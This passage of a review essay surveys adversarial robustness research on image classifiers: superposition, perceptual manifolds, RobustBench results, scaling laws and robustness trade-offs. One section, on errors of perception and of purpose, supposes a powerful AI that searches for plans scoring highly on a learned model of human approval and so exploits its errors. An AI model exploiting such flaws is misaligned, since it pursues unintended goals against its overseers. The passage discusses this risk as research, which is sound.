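
Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability by trying to change each and measuring the other. They trained 30 toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. They controlled how much the networks relied on superposition by varying how often each feature was active. Vulnerability mostly rose with superposition, but dipped temporarily when the networks arranged features in pairs pointing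 in opposite directions. Adversarial training then reduced superposition in the toy networks, so the influence ran both ways.

In ResNet-18, a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduces superposition, because nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly there. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. The autoencoder reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, since adversarial training might simplify activations in other ways. They also found that PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones in the network's last stage, as one would expect if attacks work by combining many small overlaps.

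In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built a task in which they could calculate the true label after any change to the input. All 1,000 attempted attacks failed on a small network with as many internal dimensions as classes. With fewer dimensions, the attacks worked, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps between features. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the features were unrelated and 98% of the time when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

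Stevinson and colleagues then put a narrow layer near the end of vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. An attack that makes the model classify a truck as a car also raises and lowers the scores of unrelated classes, such as ships and horses. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Overlap in this layer therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability, and it is unclear whether overlaps in earlier layers account for the rest. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they have not shown that it is necessary.

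Superposition is compatible with the work on non-robust features, because superposition concerns how a network stores what it has learned, while that work concerns what there was to learn. If superposition is the main cause, though, the fault is a side effect of an efficient design. Gorton and Lewis point out that networks would then have to give up some of the capacity they gain by packing features together in order to become robust.

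### How much of picture space is a "cat"?

The boldest recent case for a deep fault is *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Its central idea is the perceptual manifold, the set of all possible pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a class c, it is

all x with pixel values between 0 and 1 for which p(c | x) > 0.9

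where p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to class c for picture x. The set includes every picture that the network confidently calls a cat, whether or not it looks like one. Salvatore and colleagues sampled it as follows.

1. Start from static, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1.
2. Move the pixel values in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat".
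3. Bring any value outside the range 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit, and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the probability of "cat" passes 0.9, and keep the picture.

They repeated this up to a million times and measured how many dimensions the samples spread across. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the amount of variation λ in each independent direction:

participation ratio = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

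If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. Another measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. It underestimates when samples are sparse, so the network figures in the last column are lower bounds.

| CIFAR-10 pictures (3,072 pixel values) | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
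| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Standard network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Most robust networks tested | about 250 | at least 150 |

The standard network has 94.8% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. An ordinary ImageNet network gave a participation ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. The pattern also appeared in CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. Its manifolds were as large for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

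Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". A network confidently labels as cats exponentially many pictures that no person would. They think this also causes adversarial examples, because if the "cat" region nearly fills the space of pictures, every photograph of a dog must lie close to it.

A toy model makes this more precise. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid that may have fewer dimensions than the space containing it. Each dimension the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to its expected squared distance from a random picture, because 1/6 is the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the CIFAR-10 space, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for those with all 3,072.

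They then tested 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The networks with higher robust accuracy had manifolds of lower dimension, and random static was further from those manifolds. Even for the most robust networks, the figures remained far from those for photographs. Almost all samples still looked like static, but a few from the lowest-dimensional manifolds of the most robust networks were recognisable, including a deer, a dog and a horse that one network produced from manifolds with participation ratios of 80, 133 and 140.

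Salvatore and colleagues describe adversarial examples as "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They also take the slow progress on them as a warning that making AI behave as people intend, which requires good behaviour over an equally vast space of inputs, may be even harder.

### Does high dimension cause the failures?

The correlation across the 18 networks could arise in several ways. High dimension might make a network fragile. Robustness might shrink the manifold, since a network that resists attacks can't have its "cat" region right next to every dog image. Or adversarial training might separately shrink the manifold and make the network robust. A direct test would train networks to have low-dimensional manifolds without showing them any attacks, then measure their robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues did not run this test, and none of the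 18 networks was trained to reduce dimension.

The sampling method may also produce part of the result. A million pictures of pure static, without any network, would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The standard network's ratio is almost identical, at 3,060, presumably because the search barely changed the static before the network classified it as a cat. If so, the ratio partly reflects how close the manifold is to the starting points, and it should fall as that distance grows.

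Dimension alone can't determine robustness. The two linear classifiers described at the start each treat everything on one side of a flat boundary as a cat, so both "cat" regions have all 3,072 dimensions. Yet the classifier with 3,072 small weights fails on the cat photograph in the usual L-infinity ball, while the one with a single large weight does not. The ellipsoid model doesn't explain failures inside the ball either, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times as far as the ball's corner.

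The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human figures come from collections of photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings, cartoons and grainy pictures, so the full set of pictures they call cats must be larger than the photographs suggest, though it probably doesn't include the static that networks accept.

That static is the most striking evidence in the paper, and it doesn't depend on any theory of dimension. A network that is 95% accurate on photographs will confidently label noise as any class you choose. Mangal and colleagues' argument is more convincing here than for small perturbations, because the static contains no real evidence of a cat. But the search that finds these pictures starts from static and has no limit on distance, so they are not failures inside the norm ball around a photograph.

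### Would people pass the same test?

A sceptic could reply that any imperfect system fails when someone searches hard enough for its mistakes. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that Ford and colleagues use, partly supports this reply because it applies to anything that labels pictures. If a classifier mislabels more than about one in 3.5 million noisy copies of a picture (σ = 0.1), at least half of the copies lie within an L2 distance of 0.5 of an error. A person would need an error rate below that to escape this conclusion, and measuring a rate that low would take millions of trials.

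The usual comparison between people and machines also favors people. Researchers use a network's gradients to compute a perturbation that fools it, then observe that a person doesn't notice the change. An equal test would require searching for the change that most misleads that particular person, and nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. People's resistance to perturbations designed for networks therefore shows that human and machine vision differ, but it doesn't rule out small perturbations that would fool people.

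Some evidence suggests that people can detect what machines respond to. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images, and did well above chance on most of the images. This suggests that some adversarial patterns mean something to people. But because the task was to predict the computer's answer, the experiment does not show that small perturbations change what people themselves see. The paper also suggests that people may miss other predictive patterns because human eyesight is not sharp enough or because the patterns are spread too finely across the image.

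These replies weaken the argument that failing inside the ball is by itself a sign of a deeper fault. They are less effective against the experiments on non-robust features, which show not only that the networks can fail but also what they rely on.

### Errors of perception and errors of purpose

Even if networks process images in a deeply different way from people, this may reveal little about the failures that worry alignment researchers most. Christiano's 2018 essay on worst-case guarantees is mainly about malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. In a benign failure, a system in an unfamiliar situation behaves erratically or in a way that serves an outside attacker.

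A dog mislabelled as a cat is a benign failure in this sense. Christiano thought benign failures could still be catastrophic when the stakes are high, but he considered it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He had more hope of ruling out malign failures, partly because they require a system to use its intelligence for the wrong end, and researchers might be able to detect signs of this by looking inside the system. A method that removed every adversarial example from an image classifier would therefore solve a problem he was willing to leave unsolved, and it might do nothing to prevent malign failures, which he thought essential to rule out.

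Christiano acknowledged that the distinction is not always sharp. Suppose a system learns to predict what people want, then searches for the plan that scores highest on those predictions. The search will favour plans that exploit any error in the predictions, so even a slight error of perception acts like a wrong goal and could be disastrous.

Salvatore and colleagues' sampling procedure is a small working example of such a search. It looks for the input that the network scores as most like a cat, and it usually finds static. A powerful system that chose its plans by searching for those that a learned model of human approval scores highly could go wrong in the same way, with far worse results. This is the strongest link between adversarial examples and the goals of AI systems, but a search for plans would not need to stay within a small distance of any starting point.

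## How much of the norm-ball problem has been solved?

On the most studied version of the problem, CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity radius of 8/255, the best network on record classifies 73.7% of test pictures correctly under attack. The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0%, and an ordinary network scores zero. One small study suggests that people would score about 90%. If that is right, researchers have closed a little under two thirds of the gap between the 2017 network and human performance, most of it before 2021.

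### The record on CIFAR-10

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended networks for this problem. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) produced the one in first place. The table shows how the record rose, with all results measured with AutoAttack or a stronger attack. In a name such as WideResNet-34-10, 34 is the number of layers and 10 is a measure of their width.

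| Year | Network | Added training pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WideResNet-34-10 (Mądry and colleagues) | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-34-10 (TRADES) | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
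| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

*VanillaBench* gives a higher record of 75.28%, for the same network with an extra step called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal values. That figure comes from AutoAttack alone. An attack that used BPDA to get past the extra step lowered it to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the unmodified network.

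The same thing happened with two other networks. On another CIFAR-10 network, MeanSparse seemed to raise robust accuracy from 71.07% to 72.08%, but BPDA reduced it to 68.94%. On a CIFAR-100 network, which is trained on a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench shows an apparent rise from 42.66% to 44.78%, followed by a fall to 42.25%. MeanSparse probably made the networks harder for AutoAttack to test without making them more robust.

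### Where the gains came from

Several pairs of RobustBench entries differ mainly in one respect, which gives a rough idea of what helped.

| Main change | Roughly unchanged | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Better training methods, 2017 to 2022 | WideResNet-34-10, no added pictures | 44.0% → 57.8% |
| Added photographs, 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 57.1% → 65.9% |
| Larger network, 2021 | 100 million generated pictures | 58.5% → 66.1% |
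| Better generated pictures, 2021 to 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 66.1% → 70.7% |

TRADES accounts for about nine of the fourteen points in the first row. It trains the network to classify the clean picture correctly and penalizes it if its answer changes under attack. (TRADES used a slightly smaller radius, 7.9/255.) Better training did not have to sacrifice clean accuracy, which was 87.1% for the 2017 network and 88.7% for the 2022 one.

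Gains from training methods alone have nearly stopped. The best network trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images had a robust accuracy of 57.1% in 2020, and the best one now has 58.1%. Almost all of the improvement since 2020 has come from adding training images and enlarging networks.

### ImageNet

For ImageNet, where the usual radius is 4/255, the highest robust accuracy in *VanillaBench* is 62.12%. This figure may be slightly too high because the network, another MeanSparse model, was tested only with AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already reported 71.0% robust accuracy and 83.9% clean accuracy in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, but *VanillaBench* takes its networks from RobustBench and does not include theirs.

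Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for adversarial training enough to use it on more than a billion images from the web. They did most of the training on shrunken images with only one or two attack steps, then finished with a short stage on full-size images with three steps. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation.

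Their experiments show that increasing network size and training data together works best. With only ImageNet's 1.3 million training pictures, their small, medium and large networks scored 52.5%, 54.7% and 54.9% under a 20-step PGD attack, so the last increase in size added only 0.2 points. With about ten times as many pictures and longer training, the large network beat the medium one by 2.2 points, and it reached 68.2% after training on the web collection. Wang and colleagues saw no sign of a ceiling, though the final model took about 12 times the computing power of the previous best to gain 11.4 points. Open Philanthropy partly funded this work, so at least one of the field's main sponsors helped pay for a large, measurable improvement.

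More data helps much less without adversarial training. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image networks whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. The attacks' success rate was 3.2 points lower for each tenfold increase in data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in weights. At that rate, the success rate would differ by only about 13 points between the smallest and largest training sets. The two effects are hard to separate because the larger networks also tended to have more data. The study is only indirect evidence about norm balls, because its attacks covered pictures with geometric patterns, changed their style or corrupted them in other ways, with no limit on the size of the change.

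### Has progress levelled off?

Carlini argues in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that progress has "plateaued", after more than nine thousand papers on adversarial examples. When AutoAttack appeared in 2020, the best results on CIFAR-10 had been rising in roughly a straight line that, if continued, would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk four years later. Carlini suggests that the problem may have been too hard, since the attacker knows the whole network and can change any pixel.

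The CIFAR-10 record supports a milder version of this claim. It rose by about 22 points between 2017 and October 2020 but only about 8 between then and 2024, so the pace fell from roughly seven points a year to two. Nothing on RobustBench has beaten the 2024 result since. *VanillaBench* notes that the newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first. Progress on the leaderboard may have stopped partly because researchers moved on to language models and stopped submitting to it.

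The claim fits ImageNet less well, because Wang and colleagues achieved their 11-point jump in the same year that the CIFAR-10 record stopped improving. But few groups can afford training runs of that size, so a method that still works may not produce many new records.

An attacker who can try several pictures will probably fool even the record-holding CIFAR-10 model. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *The Adversarial Mind*, Carlini says that 70% accuracy means an attacker should "try 4 times and probably 1 of them works". If the attacker picks four test pictures at random, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Against the CIFAR-10 record, the chance is 70%. With 99% robust accuracy, the attacker would need about 69 pictures for an even chance. This matters when one success is enough, as when someone wants to get any one of several banned pictures past a filter.

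### The cost in clean accuracy

*VanillaBench* compares 186 defended networks with ordinary ones that had no adversarial training. The table gives the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column includes only networks with a published figure for exactly the same design.

| Problem | Mean clean accuracy, defended | Gap to best ordinary network | Same gap, ten most robust | Gap to same design |
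|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 21.2 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The estimated loss of clean accuracy from making a network robust depends heavily on the baseline. The CIFAR-10 record holder classifies 93.7% of unaltered pictures correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network, so it makes about 13 times as many mistakes. It is only 1.1 points behind the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench lists for comparison, but this understates the loss, because the ordinary network is smaller and was not trained on the 300 million generated pictures that the record holder had. A fair estimate of the loss is between 1.1 and 5.8 points.

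Under the calculation from Gilmer and colleagues described earlier, the record holder is a better choice than the best ordinary network if attackers supply more than about 7% of the pictures. For a network with the average clean and robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 list, the threshold is about 18%. Both figures assume that a mistake does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused it, and that the ordinary network fails on every attacked picture. Few systems face attackers that often, so robustness is usually worth the lost accuracy only where a successful attack does much more harm than an ordinary mistake.

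Defending a network now lowers its clean accuracy less than it used to. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of newly published defended networks rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best accuracy of an ordinary network rose from 87.5% to 91.0%. But designers can still trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy, or the reverse. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has 95.2% clean and 69.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than the record holder's, and its robust accuracy is 4 points lower.

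### A scaling law for robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far larger networks and more data could take the current approach. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They then fitted a curve to the results:

loss under attack = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training pictures. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. The other constants also come from the fit. In the full version, B and E depend on how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, so more realistic pictures lower the predicted loss.

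A training run takes roughly 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations. According to the curve, the best way to use more computing power is to enlarge the network and the training set at about the same rate. With 100 times the computing power, for example, the best network would be about 9 times as large and its training set about 11 times as large.

This advice worked. The previous record holder had 267 million weights, which the curve suggested was too many for the computing power used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same computing power to train a network with 79 million weights on more data, and robust accuracy rose from 70.7% to 71.6%. With more computing power, they then reached the record of 73.7%.

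The long-range forecast is much more pessimistic. Even with unlimited, perfect training images, robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. That is nearly a billion times the computation used to set the current record.

The 10^30 figure is highly uncertain. By the formula above, the largest run in the fit took about 2.5 × 10^20 operations, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of four billion. The estimate of human performance is also almost exactly the level at which the curve flattens, so a small error in either number changes the answer by orders of magnitude. In addition, the curve describes one kind of network and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that further progress needs better algorithms and designs. The forecast is good evidence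 that scaling up today's method will not solve the norm-ball problem, but it provides little evidence about what a different method could do.

### How well do people do?

The human estimate comes from the 2,629 test pictures that the record-holding network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions. The people were right about 64% of the time on average, and GPT-4 was right 44% of the time. If people got all of the other 7,371 altered pictures right, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%.

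The people did about 25% better on the unaltered versions, so the attack had made many pictures harder for them too. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. On the remaining altered pictures, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%.

This was a small test with three volunteers, and it probably overstates how robust people are. The attack was designed to fool the network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note that the test did not measure how people would do against attacks designed to fool them. The human score and the limit of the fitted curve are both near 90%, but this may be a coincidence, because the curve describes networks facing attacks designed against them.

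### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Slow progress might mean that the problem is impossible, or only that a solution is hard to learn from the available data. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues proved in 2019 that accuracy and robustness can conflict. In their example, a classifier has one strong clue, which points to the right class 95% of the time, and many weak clues, which are almost useless separately but more than 99% reliable together. The attacker can't reverse the strong clue, but can shift every weak clue slightly so that together they point to the wrong class.

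A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack. To do better on clean inputs, it has to let the weak clues overrule the strong one, and an attacker can exploit that. If the strong clue is right with probability p and the classifier's error rate on clean inputs is δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%.

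The proof assumes that the strong clue is sometimes wrong, which means no robust classifier can be perfect. In reply, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found in 2020 that standard datasets of real images meet the separation condition described earlier, so a classifier could in principle be right everywhere in every ball.

This reply convincingly rebuts the idea that CIFAR-10 itself forces a trade-off. It also counts against Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible, at least for robustness as the benchmark measures it. Some function labels every test picture correctly throughout its ball, even if people would disagree with some of its labels. But the reply assumes that the pictures in a dataset represent all the pictures a classifier might be given.

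### How much data does robustness need?

A robust classifier may exist and still be very hard to learn. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this for a simple case in which each class is a bell-curve cloud of points. Suppose a picture has 3,072 pixel values. In cat pictures, each value averages +1 or −1 according to a fixed pattern, and in dog pictures the signs are reversed. Random noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to each value.

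1. A learner takes a single cat picture and uses its pixel values as the weights of a linear classifier. New cat pictures then score about 3,070 on average and typically vary by about 525, so the classifier is almost never wrong.
2. An attacker who can change every value by 0.5 lowers the score by about 3,880. The classifier now fails on roughly 94% of cat pictures.
3. If the learner averages ten cat pictures instead, much of the noise in the weights cancels. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 1,750, and the classifier withstands nearly every attack.

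One example is enough for accuracy here, but not for robustness. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) summarise the general result that, in L-infinity, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least in proportion to ε²√d / log d, where d is the number of pixel values. Quadrupling the number of pixel values therefore roughly doubles the minimum number of examples.

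Prach and Lampert prove that the gap can be far larger. In their construction for a training set of 50,000 examples, each input has 23 values. The first 22 are each +1 or −1, which allows about 4.2 million combinations, and a random rule assigns each combination to one of two classes. The last value is tiny, and its sign indicates the class.

An ordinary classifier can classify every example correctly by reading that sign. But an attacker can set the tiny value to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the random rule. The training examples reveal the rule for at most 1.2% of the combinations, and on the rest the classifier can only guess. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most about 50.6%, even though a perfect robust classifier exists. The classes are also well separated, so the reply of Yang and colleagues does not resolve the problem.

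This is a worst case, because a random rule has no pattern to learn, while real cats have a lot in common. Prach and Lampert also prove that exponentially many examples are always enough if some robust classifier exists. That guarantee is no more practical, since it requires about 10^3,700 pictures for CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

Their experiments suggest that real pictures resemble the construction, but more mildly. They removed the 512 directions in which CIFAR-10 pictures vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on the rest still reached about 85% accuracy, using differences so small that an attacker could easily overwrite them. They then restored the 16 directions with the most variation. An ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on these pictures, but a Lipschitz network trained for robustness reached only 35% robust accuracy.

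Network size did not seem to be the obstacle. Prach and Lampert trained a Lipschitz network that was provably robust on almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images, even at an L2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. More data reliably helped, as described earlier, and it helped much more than longer training on the same data.

The success of generated pictures complicates this explanation. RobustBench does not count them as extra data, because the image generators were trained only on CIFAR-10's training set. Yet they helped raise robust accuracy from about 58% to 73.7%, and one network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on generated pictures alone reached 71.7%. The original 50,000 photographs must therefore contain much more of the information needed for robustness than direct adversarial training has extracted.

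## Does robustness inside the ball carry over to other changes in an image?

Attackers, bad weather and a tilted camera can all change an image in ways that fall outside any small ball. Progress on robustness inside the ball matters for worst-case reliability only if some of it carries over to such changes.

Shifting an image by one pixel can move it far outside the usual balls. In a CIFAR-10-size image of alternating one-pixel-wide black and white columns, shifting the pattern sideways by one pixel swaps black and white in every column. A person sees the same stripes, but all 3,072 pixel values have changed by 1, the largest change possible, so a certificate at 8/255 does not cover the shifted image.

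### Other norms and small shifts

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh proved that resisting one kind of change can rule out resisting another. Their proof uses the same kind of artificial data as that of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong clue and many weak ones. Suppose the strong clue is usually +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Each of 10,000 weak clues averages +0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, with random noise of standard deviation 1.

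An L-infinity attacker who can change every value by 0.06 can make a cat's weak clues look exactly like a dog's, but can hardly affect the strong clue. An L1 attacker, whose changes may total at most 2, can flip a dog's strong clue from −1 to +1 while hardly affecting the sum of the weak ones. Both attacks produce an input with a cat's strong clue and a dog's weak clues. No classifier can tell whether such an input started as a cat or a dog, so its accuracy, averaged over the two attacks, cannot exceed the 50% it would get by always answering "cat". Tramèr and Boneh proved nearly the same result for L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts, which can hide the strong clue by moving it among the weak ones.

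Real images may not behave this way, so they also trained networks on CIFAR-10. The L-infinity radius was 4/255, half the usual value. The L1 limit was 7.8, enough to change nearly eight pixel values from 0 to 1. The spatial attack tried rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under L-infinity attack | Under L1 attack | Under rotations and shifts |
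|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.9% |
| L-infinity | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 8.9% |
| L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | – |
| Rotations and shifts | 94.9% | 0.0% | – | 82.5% |
| L-infinity and L1 | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | – |
| L-infinity and rotations and shifts | 93.1% | 69.6% | – | 75.2% |

L-infinity training improved robustness to rotations and shifts by only three points. L1 training protected substantially against L-infinity attacks, but L-infinity training protected much less against L1 attacks. Training on two attacks together worked fairly well, so the strict conflict found in the artificial data does not have to occur on CIFAR-10.

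Even this protection did not fully cover mixtures of the two attacks. The network in the last row classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose either a pixel change or a rotation and shift, but only 56.0% when the attacker could combine a weaker version of each.

Tramèr and Boneh studied an MNIST network trained at an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Its accuracy was 91.1% under L-infinity attack but only 12.1% under L1 attack and 11.3% under L2 attack. They traced this difference to the network's first layer, which had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0, and an L-infinity attacker cannot push them past that threshold. An L1 or L2 attacker can, by making larger changes to fewer pixels.

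More recent networks have similar weaknesses. Talluri tested leading RobustBench models in several norms and reports a gap of 23.5 points between average and worst-case robustness. Talluri also summarises a 2023 benchmark by Sihui Dai and colleagues, who tested 16 defended networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. Under the worst of these attacks, the networks did worse than random guessing. That result depends partly on the maximum attack strengths, but it suggests that good average scores can hide severe failures.

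A ranking of defences at one radius may not hold at another, even in the same norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest change that fools a network on each picture, which gives its robust accuracy at every radius. If those changes are 3/255, 6/255, 10/255 and 20/255 for four pictures, the network's accuracy is 50% at a radius of 8/255 and 25% at 12/255. Nearly every defence changed rank at radii other than those RobustBench uses. On CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved at least five places in L2, and on ImageNet all ten networks moved at least two places in L-infinity.

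Scionis and colleagues propose ranking defences by how far each falls below the best result at each radius, added up over all radii. This avoids relying on one arbitrary radius, but makes a defence's score depend on which other networks are in the comparison.

### Attacks that nobody trained for

A defender rarely knows what an attacker will try. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them against eight attacks. Some attacks warped the picture or added fog, snow or striped textures. Each attack searched for the most harmful version of its effect, and light snow chosen this way did more damage than heavy random snow.

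A network's score on each attack is the sum of its accuracies at six attack strengths, as a percentage of the best results from networks trained on that attack. A score of 100 means that the network matches those results. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks other than L-infinity and L2.

| Training ball | Clean accuracy | L-infinity score | Score on six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
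| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 0.6 | 86.6% | 38.0 | 27.1 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, 18.8 | 68.3% | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Small balls gave good value. Training at an L-infinity radius of 1/255 more than doubled the score on the other attacks and cost half a point of clean accuracy. Beyond about 8/255, a larger L-infinity ball made networks worse against the other attacks, although their L-infinity scores were higher than at 4/255. Anyone who measured only L-infinity robustness would have taken this for progress. L2 training did not show the same decline, though its benefits had levelled off by a radius of 18.8. (These photographs have 150,528 pixel values, so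 an L2 change of 9.4, spread evenly, is only about 6/255 per value.)

Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together raised the best score only from 50.7 to 50.9. Kang and colleagues also found that AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits and uses no attacks, raised a standard network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its clean accuracy.

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the paper in 2023 under the same title, with eighteen new attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The last column of the next table shows average accuracy under eight of their attacks.

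| Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 22.3% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
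| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Adversarial training helped, raising ConvNeXt-base's score on the unseen attacks from 9.7% to 22.3%. But DINOv2, a large network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures, did better than any of the adversarially trained networks in the table and kept much more of its clean accuracy. In a similar result, the 2025 study by Zimmerli and colleagues found that attacks without a size limit succeeded less often against larger networks. DINOv2 is still not safe against someone who can set pixel values, because an attack inside the ball fools it on most pictures.

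Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as a stronger baseline than L-infinity training, but their ResNet-50 results support this only weakly. The L2 network's whole advantage comes from one attack, which alters the image in its JPEG-compressed form. Against that attack, the L2 network is 39.7% accurate and the L-infinity network is 6.9% accurate. Across the other seven attacks, they average 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

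Kaufmann and colleagues improved L-infinity training at 4/255 on CIFAR-10 by adding PixMix, which blends training pictures with other images. Accuracy under unseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and clean accuracy rose by two percentage points. PixMix alone reached only 15.0% under attack, so training in the ball provided a large part of the protection.

### Corruptions and new photographs

Blur, fog and camera noise also change pictures, but no attacker chooses the worst version. Croce and colleagues tested networks from RobustBench on CIFAR-10 pictures with these kinds of corruption. Adversarially trained networks tended to do significantly better than ordinary ones, especially if they were trained against attacks within an L2 ball. This fits the link Ford and colleagues found between adversarial examples and errors on noisy pictures. Higher accuracy on clean pictures can't explain the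 gain, because the robust networks are usually less accurate on them.

The evidence on new photographs is weaker. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher robust accuracy also did better on two similar datasets from other sources. But those networks often had higher clean accuracy too, which could explain the result.

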